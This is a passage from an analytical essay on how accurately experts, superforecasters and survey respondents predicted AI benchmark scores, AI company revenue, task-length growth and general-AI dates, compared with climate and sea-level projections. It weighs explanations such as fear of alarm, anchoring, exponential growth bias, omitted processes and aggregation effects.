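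About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the result on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue, so even people who had allowed for uncertainty often failed to anticipate how fast the companies would grow.

### Benchmarks with little room left

No system can score above 100%, so a forecast close to 100% can only be slightly too low. In practice the limit is often lower, because some problems have faulty answers or tests. This ceiling effect can make forecasters look less biased as scores approach the limit, even if their forecasting has not improved.

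The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and some respondents reasoned that scores would level off at around 90%. If 90% was the practical limit, the forecast could have been at most two points too low but up to 33 points too high, because the record was 55% when the survey opened. For MATH in 2022, by contrast, there was far more room above the forecast than below it.

A benchmark's maximum score also hides disagreement between forecasters. Someone who expects AI to become a useful coding assistant and someone who expects it to replace programmers may both forecast a score of 90%, and the result cannot show which of them understood AI better.

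One way to compare forecasts at different levels is to convert percentages to odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. Odds have no upper limit. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and 90% means odds of 9.

| Benchmark | Odds forecast | Odds achieved | Achieved ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 7.0 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 1.63 | 4.56 | 2.8 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 1.50 | 2.65 | 1.8 |
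| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 7.33 | 4.24 | 0.6 |

By this measure, the Cybench miss was still much smaller than the MATH miss, so the ceiling does not explain all of the improvement. But quantities with no ceiling may be harder to forecast. Revenue has no ceiling, and respondents' revenue forecast was their least accurate. The length of task that AI systems can complete has no ceiling either, and forecasts of it have also been too low.

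### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round held in November and December 2025. Panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The benchmark's creators had reported in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that the best model, working without external tools, solved none of these problems.

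The median expert expected the record to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The miss is large in percentage points but is based on very few problems. A reader commented on the Institute's post that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A system that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Developers also test many models, and the question counts only the best score, so one lucky result is enough to raise it. GPT-5.2 was probably better than the experts expected, but this test can't show by how much.

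The panelists also disagreed widely. Although the median forecast was low, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### Early results for 2026

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of software task they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest task that any system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

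On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was about 20 minutes short of the other two, with more than seven months to go. A record can stand for months, so those two forecasts may not prove too low, but progress would have to almost stop.

The experts' median implied that task length would double about every seven months. Weeks earlier, two of the forecasters in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had put the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. If task length had doubled every four months, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to more than six by the end of December. The panel seems to have expected the recent pace to slow.

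Its longer-range forecasts suggest the same. If the length of tasks that systems can handle doubled every seven months from 3.4 hours, it would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027. The median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts.

Cotra forecast that by December 2026, AI systems would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. This implied that their time horizon would double about every five months, from just under five hours. By March, the forecast already looked too low, but her other forecasts for the year give a more mixed picture. In January, she named five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI systems would manage during 2026, and five harder ones that she thought they had about a 20% chance of managing.

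Planned Obsolescence judged that by mid-August AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, two of the easier tasks. They had probably also completed a third, making a simple story-based game. It was unclear whether they could organise a child's birthday party, and they seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film. Among the harder tasks, they had proved new mathematical results but perhaps could not write them up well enough for a leading journal. No system was close to organising a wedding.

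Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count of completed tasks gives only weak support for that. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks during the year, or roughly three by mid-August if they were spread evenly, and it had completed three or four. The rest of the support must come from her impression of how close the other tasks were and how far ahead mathematics was.

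The panel may also have underestimated how quickly AI would get better at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute thought by July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, meaning that their results were "statistically indistinguishable".

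The 2028 forecast could still prove accurate, because reaching parity is easier than winning. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, on a separate set of questions, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by a trivial and statistically insignificant margin. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that were too high

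Many people expected too much of AI in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public claims and grades them. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, which the grader marked as mostly false. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, but none did. Bold public claims are a poor sample of forecasts, but these show that not all forecasts were too low.

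*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop until machines far surpass humans, and it includes numbers that readers could later check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the group's own review from early 2026, estimates that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. The group later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes about 16.

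This error arose partly because the scenario was based on 2027, the forecasters' most likely single year for human-level AI. Their medians were somewhat later, because they thought a long delay was more likely than a much earlier arrival. A forecast based on their medians would have been slower and probably closer to what happened.

The grade also depends on a starting point that the group later revised. One of the measures was uplift, the amount by which AI tools speed up AI researchers and programmers. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had set its estimate for early 2025 too high, because METR had not yet published a study in which the tools slowed programmers down. It thought uplift had only reached that estimate by late 2025. But revenue ran ahead of the scenario, according to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts by someone who took part in the grading.

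By November 2026 the group thought that reality was ahead of the scenario on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and METR's guess that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that the scenario reached five months later. But METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end of that range reality could be no further ahead than the scenario.

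Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argues that real research work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI systems complete far shorter pieces of it than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. The length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either predicted.

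The two accounts concern different companies, since Naam had little data from Anthropic. They also measure different things. AI could greatly speed up a laboratory by doing thousands of short tasks, even if it cannot be trusted with a long one. So whether *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast depends on which of its predictions a reader considers most important.

### Dates for general AI

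The revision test is the only test available so far for forecasts of when general AI will arrive. Median dates need careful interpretation, because they should move later as time passes without general AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and her median is five years away. If a year passes without it and she learns nothing else, her median is still five years away, so the date has moved a year later.

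Metaculus users predict when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system. Their median date moved later between 2025 and 2026, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. Earlier forecasts now look somewhat too fast, but a delay of up to a year over that period could come from the passage of time alone. The question's rules may also have contributed to the delay, because a single system must pass several specific tests, including a strict form of the Turing test and one based on an old video game, and developers have little reason to arrange all of them.

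AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading machine learning conferences about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

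The first revision moved the date one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, even though six years without such machines could have pushed it as late as 2067. This meant that researchers had become more optimistic about the pace of progress. The second revision moved the date 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Both revisions went in the direction expected if the earlier forecasts were too slow.

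Two revisions in the same direction are still weak evidence of bias, and the release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys may have justified the larger revision. Each survey also had different respondents (2,778 in 2023), so no single group of forecasters made these revisions.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, rather than every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. That was 48 years earlier than in 2022, but 69 years later than the date for the similar question about tasks. Because rephrasing a question can move the answer by decades, a shift of 13 years may be weak evidence of what researchers believe.

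The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panelists twice to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 corresponds to the most important technology of a century. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But while 15% of the participants raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point.

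The *AI 2027* group has published the most frequent revisions, moving its dates both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029, well after the scenario's date. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates became slightly earlier again in August. In November, all of the group's forecasters thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

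Three changes in the same direction within a year could mean that the group was reacting too slowly to news. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi makes this complaint about the November revisions generally. He thinks METR's findings should not have surprised anyone who believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own progress, and that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He also warns that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

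## Whether the errors share a cause

Any common cause would have to explain the predictions that were right or too high as well as those that were too low. It also matters whether the cause is meant to explain predictions that were too low or predictions that were too reassuring, since these are not always the same.

| Prediction | Compared with what happened | Error on the reassuring side? |
|---|---|---|
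| Arctic sea ice loss, 2007 models, judged in 2012 | Too low | Yes |
| Arctic sea ice loss since 2005, newer models | Too high | No |
| Ice-free Arctic summer before 2020 | Too high | No |
| Sea level, 1996 report, over 30 years | Slightly too low | Yes |
| Sea level, 2001 report | Too low | Yes |
| Sea level from ice sheets, 2007 report | Too low | Yes |
| Local sea level, 2013 report | About right | Neither |
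| Ocean warming, and rainfall in rainy regions | Too low | Yes |
| Temperature, 17 early projections as a group | About right | Neither |
| Temperature, 1990 report, judged in 2012 | Too high | No |
| Temperature, newest models without screening | Too high | No |
| Arctic ozone loss, 1992 warning | Too high | No |
| MATH and MMLU, Hypermind and the 2022 tournament | Too low | Disputed |
| Video recognition, 2022 | Slightly too low | Disputed |
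| QuALITY, and Olympiad gold by 2025 | Too low | Disputed |
| Recognising altered images, 2022 | Too high | Yes |
| OSWorld, 2025 | Too low | Disputed |
| Cybench, and OpenAI's weapons rating, 2025 | Too low | Yes |
| RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 2025 | About right | Neither |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | Too high | Disputed |
| Revenue of AI companies, 2025 | Too low | Disputed |
| Public concern about technology, 2025 | Too high | Disputed |
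| *AI 2027*, pace of progress in 2025 | Too high | Disputed |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Too low | Disputed |
| Length of AI software tasks, 2026 | Probably too low | Disputed |
| Carbon capture and cheaper green hydrogen, 2024 | Too high | Yes |

In the twelve rows on climate and ozone, five predictions were too low and five too high. All the low predictions were more reassuring than the outcome and none of the high ones were, so these cases can't show whether scientists underestimate change or avoid alarm. The forecasts for robust image recognition and climate technology are more useful here because they were both too high and too reassuring. They count against a general tendency to predict too little change but fit a tendency to err on the reassuring side.

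Most of the AI rows are marked "disputed" because people disagree about whether faster progress is bad news. More people would agree that faster progress is bad news for Cybench and the weapons rating, since skill at hacking or at helping to make weapons is dangerous if misused.

### Fear of crying wolf

Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists fear overpredicting more than underpredicting. Suppose a scientist considers each centimetre of overpredicted sea level three times as bad as a centimetre of underprediction. Her best choice is to publish her 25th percentile, and if she is otherwise well calibrated, three in four outcomes will be higher. In general, if overprediction is k times as bad, the best figure to publish is the one that the outcome has a 1/(1 + k) probability of falling below.

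Forecasters who fear raising a false alarm should understate alarming change and overstate protective change, especially where a false alarm would harm them most. The IPCC's treatment of ice flow in 2007 fits this pattern, and so does Jonathan Shanklin's remark about scientists' private guesses. The errors on carbon capture and robustness are in the expected direction, but those forecasters had little to fear, because a contest participant whose number was too high would have lost little more than some prize money. The temperature projections fit the pattern badly. Of the seven early projections that missed, four were too high and three too low, which is roughly what one would expect from modellers who minded both errors equally.

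The errors in the AI Digest survey are also hard to explain this way. Most of its respondents saw a serious risk of disaster from AI, so they can't have been very reluctant to sound alarming. Epoch AI thinks they were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else, yet they expected little more than half the revenue that the companies reached. Their forecast for OpenAI's weapons rating was also too low. Many argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats, and they underestimated how much a model could help people with only basic training.

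In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. If fear of alarming conclusions had made the short-term forecasts less accurate, the participants most willing to give high estimates of risk should have been more accurate than the others. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI.

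Brysse and colleagues point out that Shanklin mixed up two stories when he described the fear. He said that if you cry wolf too often, nobody believes you any more, "and the sky does fall in". The boy who cried wolf loses his credibility, so people ignore a real wolf. In the other story, the animals believe Chicken Little when she panics over a falling acorn, and a fox eats them.

A forecaster who is not worried about her reputation may still doubt a new alarm because most past alarms were false. The superforecasters who recalled decades of premature claims about AI reasoned this way, and they would presumably have given the same answer in private. Their forecasts can seem to reflect a fear of embarrassment even if the forecasters had only chosen a poor precedent.

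### Anchoring on the present

Some forecasters start from today's value or trend and adjust too little. They predict too little change when change speeds up and too much when it slows down, whether or not the change is alarming.

On Cybench, where the median forecast from AI Digest's respondents was 20 points too low, Epoch AI found that some had not extrapolated the existing trend and had written only that the benchmark was hard. On RE-Bench, the respondents with the lowest forecasts gave little reasoning, and some called their number a naive guess.

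In psychology, exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate accelerating growth. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series that followed y = e^(bx). Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that the answers fit a simple model in which people continue the series as if the growth rate were βb instead of b, with β typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles every month, it grows 32-fold in five months, but a person with a β of 0.2 expects it only to double.

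The same error appears with real quantities. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

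In the third study, all participants were told the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, and were asked to predict the number 15 days ahead. One group predicted it directly. The other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final predictions were 173% higher. Both groups had the same information, so the first group's low predictions came from how they used it.

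Neither financial rewards for accuracy nor mathematical training seems to remove the bias. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* found it in a survey that rewarded accuracy, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found it in people with advanced mathematical education. Awareness of the bias doesn't remove it either. In one of the experiments in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% to 91% of those predicting case numbers expected other people to underestimate the numbers, but most participants then underestimated them too.

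Forecasters of AI companies' revenue did much better than the participants in these laboratory experiments. Their median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, and the true factor was about 4.8. In Wagenaar's terms, they used roughly 0.8 of the true exponent (ln 3.4 ÷ ln 4.8). The expert panel's forecast for the length of AI software tasks may turn out similarly. If that length doubles every four months through 2026, the panel's median forecast will have used about 0.6 of the true exponent.

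Growth bias is a poor explanation for the errors in the MATH forecasts. The record had barely moved for over a year before Minerva, so forecasters had no rising curve to misread. Growth bias also explains the sea ice projections poorly, because they were calculated, not judged by eye. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudge a falling series much less than a rising one, so even a scientist judging the ice by eye would have had an easier task.

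The forecasts for carbon capture and hydrogen contradict the explanation of anchoring on the current level, because participants expected large changes that did not happen. They may have extended a trend in plans and announcements, but that would be a different anchor, and choosing the anchor after seeing the result makes it too easy to explain any error.

### Slow learning from strong evidence

Anchoring should also make forecasters learn too slowly, and psychologists have tested this since the 1960s. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 70 red and 30 blue poker chips, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back. If eight are red and four blue, the odds that she is drawing from the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. In his 1968 account of such experiments, Ward Edwards called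 the usual result conservatism, because people revise their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments of this kind. People were less conservative when each piece of data carried little information, but their starting probabilities and the amount of data they saw made no difference. They learned more when they were paid for good answers. Payment may therefore weaken conservatism but not growth bias, although the later surveys and these experiments used different tasks.

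Other experiments have found that people change their minds too much, and *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews the evidence on both sides. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. In a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The paper suggests that people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely, so their reactions vary less than the evidence does.

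Minerva was strong evidence that AI could improve quickly at mathematics. Hypermind's forecasters then moved their median for June 2023 about 89% of the way to the eventual result, and the tournament's superforecasters also didn't raise their forecasts enough. OpenAI's o3 was strong evidence too, but the people who forecast FrontierMath results after it expected too much progress.

Slow learning could also explain why the IPCC's 2007 report allowed so little for faster ice flow, although the IPCC said this was because nobody could yet calculate the effect.

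### Processes without a number

An assessor who can't quantify a process may leave it out, which has the same effect on the total as entering zero. Brysse and colleagues write that scientists who want to be objective sometimes refuse to give an estimate, and they call this "the ultimate version of under-prediction". As Schmidt's objection implied, this description is accurate only when the missing process would add to the change.

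Omitted factors explain more of the errors in the table than fear or anchoring do. The IPCC left further speed-up in ice flow out of its sea-level total and carbon from thawing permafrost out of its projections. Forecasters in 2021 had no estimate of how much the methods behind Minerva would help. Omission also explains why the early climate models that left out the ocean's slow warming were too sensitive. It might explain the carbon capture error as well, if participants counted companies' plans but not delays in financing and building plants.

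Almost every wrong prediction leaves something out. A fair test of whether omissions are the shared cause therefore requires a list, made before the outcome is known, of the missing processes and the direction in which each would probably shift the result. The IPCC made such a list for ice flow in 2007, and the error was in the direction where the IPCC had said it could be larger. Nobody made one for the MATH benchmark at the time, and Steinhardt's list a year later missed one of the important sources of progress.

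Some forecasters could have calculated that their forecasts were too low. Hypermind's second MMLU forecast, for example, was below what a combination of existing systems would already have scored. Missing data can't explain that error, but the forecasters might have made little effort because they were paid little.

The sea ice models are a mixed case because they omit the range of ice thicknesses but also contain a wrong value, since their ice is too thick.

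### Averages and consensus

Most of these predictions came from groups. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why the average of many people's probabilities is usually too close to 50%.

Their first reason is that probabilities are bounded. If the best available estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Random errors therefore pull the average towards the middle, though they don't shift the median. The second reason affects the median too. Each forecaster knows she has only part of the evidence, so she sensibly gives a less extreme probability. If a hundred people say 60% for a hundred different reasons, somebody who knew all the reasons would be much more confident.

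The remedy is to raise the odds of the group's forecast, p, to a power a, which gives the probability pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). Setting a to 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a larger a pushes it towards 0 or 100%. Baron and colleagues tested this on a forecasting study with 1,973 participants in its first year, using 80 two-answer questions about international events. They looked for the a that gave the lowest Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities.

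| Group and method | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

When *a* is 2.43, a forecast of 70% becomes 89%. The experts needed less correction than the others, presumably because they felt they were missing less. The researchers chose *a* using the same questions they used to measure the improvement, so the gain might be smaller on new questions. They have since found cases where the forecasts were already too extreme before any correction.

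This correction moves the AI forecasts in the wrong direction. The superforecasters gave the eventual MATH score a 9.3% probability, which a correction with a = 1.78 lowers to 1.7%. Their 2.3% for an Olympiad gold medal falls to about 0.1%. If averaging had made these forecasts too moderate, the group's combined evidence would have justified even lower numbers. Averaging towards 50% therefore can't explain why the superforecasters gave too little probability to fast progress.

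Groups can also produce low estimates by discarding outliers. Suppose five scientists expect the sea to rise by 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.0 metres. Their average is 0.86 metres, but if the chair drops the highest and lowest figures, it falls to 0.63. The chair has treated both ends alike and need not be averse to dramatic results. The average falls because the highest figure is much further from the rest than the lowest is. An even-handed procedure would therefore lower any set of estimates skewed upwards in this way, whereas Brysse and colleagues think that consensus procedures specifically avoid dramatic outcomes.

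Ice sheets are a good candidate for this effect because their worst outcomes lie much further from the central estimate than their best outcomes do. But the effect would lower the average and the top of the range more than the median. It can't be the main reason the AI forecasts were too low, because the small group Samotsvety and many individual forecasters were low as well.

### Luck and memorable misses

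Some of the errors in the table were probably due to luck, such as the timing of Minerva's release and part of the Arctic's steepest ice loss. Errors due to luck should even out over time. The temperature errors have, and the sea ice errors partly have, but the MATH forecasts were also far too low for 2024 and 2025, and the ice sheets' contribution to sea level is still above the 2007 projection.

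People also remember striking misses and forget forecasts that came close. This selective memory probably makes underprediction seem more general than it is, since less famous sets of forecasts, such as the early temperature projections and the resolved AI questions on Metaculus, look roughly balanced. But it can't explain the underprediction in the contests, because Steinhardt chose his four benchmarks in 2021 and the tournament's organisers chose their questions in 2022, before anyone knew which would produce a striking miss.

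A rough calculation shows how much the choice of cases matters. If we count sea ice, sea level, language benchmarks, robustness and climate technology as five independent cases, all five erred on the reassuring side from the viewpoint of somebody who thinks fast AI progress is dangerous. The chance of that without any bias is 1 in 32, and Brysse and colleagues had named the direction in 2013, before any of the AI contests. But adding the 1992 ozone warning and the newest climate models, which both erred on the alarming side, makes the count five out of seven, and at least five would err on the reassuring side 23% of the time by chance. Somebody who welcomes AI progress would also count the language benchmarks as erring on the alarming side, leaving four out of seven.

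### Paid forecasters and computer models

Published comparisons between climate assessments and AI forecasts are hard to find. Brysse and colleagues drew parallels outside climate science with ozone and dinosaurs, and Garnaut drew one with the Chinese economy. The closest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2022 tournament, which presents the AI results alongside those for climate technology but gives no common explanation for them.

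A shared cause would have to explain both the contest forecasters' errors and those in the sea ice projections. The forecasters earned money for accuracy and risked little embarrassment, so fear of raising a false alarm probably doesn't explain their errors. The sea ice projections came from computer models, so fear, growth bias and slow learning can't have caused those errors directly. Scientists' fears and intuitions could still have shaped the models during tuning, but nobody has shown that they did.

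The best candidate for a shared cause is the habit of giving full weight to what has been quantified and none to the rest. A paid forecaster can have this habit, and so can a modelling team that includes only the processes it knows how to simulate. The same standard of proof may explain the habit in both cases. Brysse and colleagues cite Thomas Kuhn's observation that established knowledge is the default in science and that anyone with a new claim carries the burden of proof. In 2007 the default was that ice would keep flowing at its current rate. For forecasters of MATH in 2021, it was that language models would keep improving roughly as they had, and their forecasts were low even though they had a financial stake in being right.

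The argument against a shared cause is that leaving out processes that can't yet be quantified makes predictions too low only where those processes mostly add to the change. That was true of ice flow and of new training methods, but for separate reasons: the physics of ice and the number of researchers working on language models. On this view, climate assessors and AI forecasters made the same kind of mistake, and it is partly a coincidence that both ended up too low. Forecasts made since late 2024 slightly support this view, because forecasters still had no numbers for future methods, yet their errors on benchmarks went both ways.

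### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of the fear of crying wolf is to ask the same experts for two estimates, one given anonymously with a payment for accuracy and one given under their own names for a published assessment. Half would start with the anonymous estimate and half with the public one. If fear affects the public estimates, most experts' anonymous estimates will be higher for sea level rise and lower for something welcome, such as carbon capture. Anchoring and missing numbers would affect both estimates equally.

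Such a study could be as small as Bamber and colleagues' 2018 workshops, which had 22 experts. If fear made no difference and no expert gave the same figure twice, the chance that 17 or more of the 22 would give a higher figure in private would be less than 1%. Researchers would not have to wait until 2100, because they would compare each expert's two answers with each other rather than with the outcome. Experts might remember their first answer and repeat it, so a larger study could assign each person to only one condition. Finding no difference would not rule out the possibility that restraint shapes what scientists privately believe.

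Existing forecasts can't show whether the errors come from fear or from an expectation of steady change, because the welcome developments in the table were also slow. New questions could separate the two explanations. Forecasters could predict how well AI systems detect attempts to misuse them, a welcome ability that can improve overnight with a new release. They could also predict something alarming that changes slowly, such as the number of nuclear warheads.

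| Kind of change | Fear of crying wolf | Expecting steady change |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming, can jump | Too low | Too low |
| Welcome, can jump | Too high | Too low |
| Alarming, slow | Too low | Too high |
| Welcome, slow | Too high | Too high |

The organisers would have to sort the questions in advance. Otherwise they would be tempted to call a quantity "slow" because it had turned out slower than people predicted.

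Some evidence of this kind will come in 2030, when the tournament's next group of questions resolves, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One question is what share of electricity will come from solar and wind. Manufacturers can expand solar power much faster than anyone has expanded carbon capture, and most people would welcome a higher share, so if the 2022 forecasts prove too low, fear of sounding alarming can't be the reason. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The organisers fixed the whole list of questions in 2022, so selective memory can't affect which forecasts are counted.

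Organisers could test for anchoring and growth bias by changing what forecasters see. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each extrapolated 20 graphs. They underestimated growth most on ordinary scales at advanced stages of an epidemic, and came close to the right answer on logarithmic scales, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. A forecasting site could show the record length of AI tasks on an ordinary scale to half its users and on a logarithmic scale to the rest, or ask half of them for monthly estimates up to December, as Lammers and colleagues did. If growth bias is lowering the forecasts, users who see the logarithmic scale or give monthly estimates should forecast higher numbers. The site could also hide the current score from some users to test the contest participant's suspicion that displaying it had kept forecasts low.

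Testing the missing-numbers explanation would require changing the forecast form. Half the forecasters would enter a figure for progress from sources nobody has named, and the other half would answer as usual. If omissions cause the errors, the first group should forecast more accurately on benchmarks that jump. For slow projects such as carbon capture, that group would also need a line for unforeseen delays, because a line for unforeseen progress alone would push every forecast upwards.

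Baron and colleagues suggest a question that would measure how far people tone down their answers. After saying whether an event will happen and how sure they are, forecasters would estimate their chance of being right if they had all the available information. Baron and colleagues warn that the answers would be noisy, since forecasters have to guess what they don't know. IPCC authors could answer the same question about ice sheets before their first meeting. If they gave similar central estimates but expected to be much more confident with their colleagues' evidence, there would be reason for the final report to express more confidence than any one author had.
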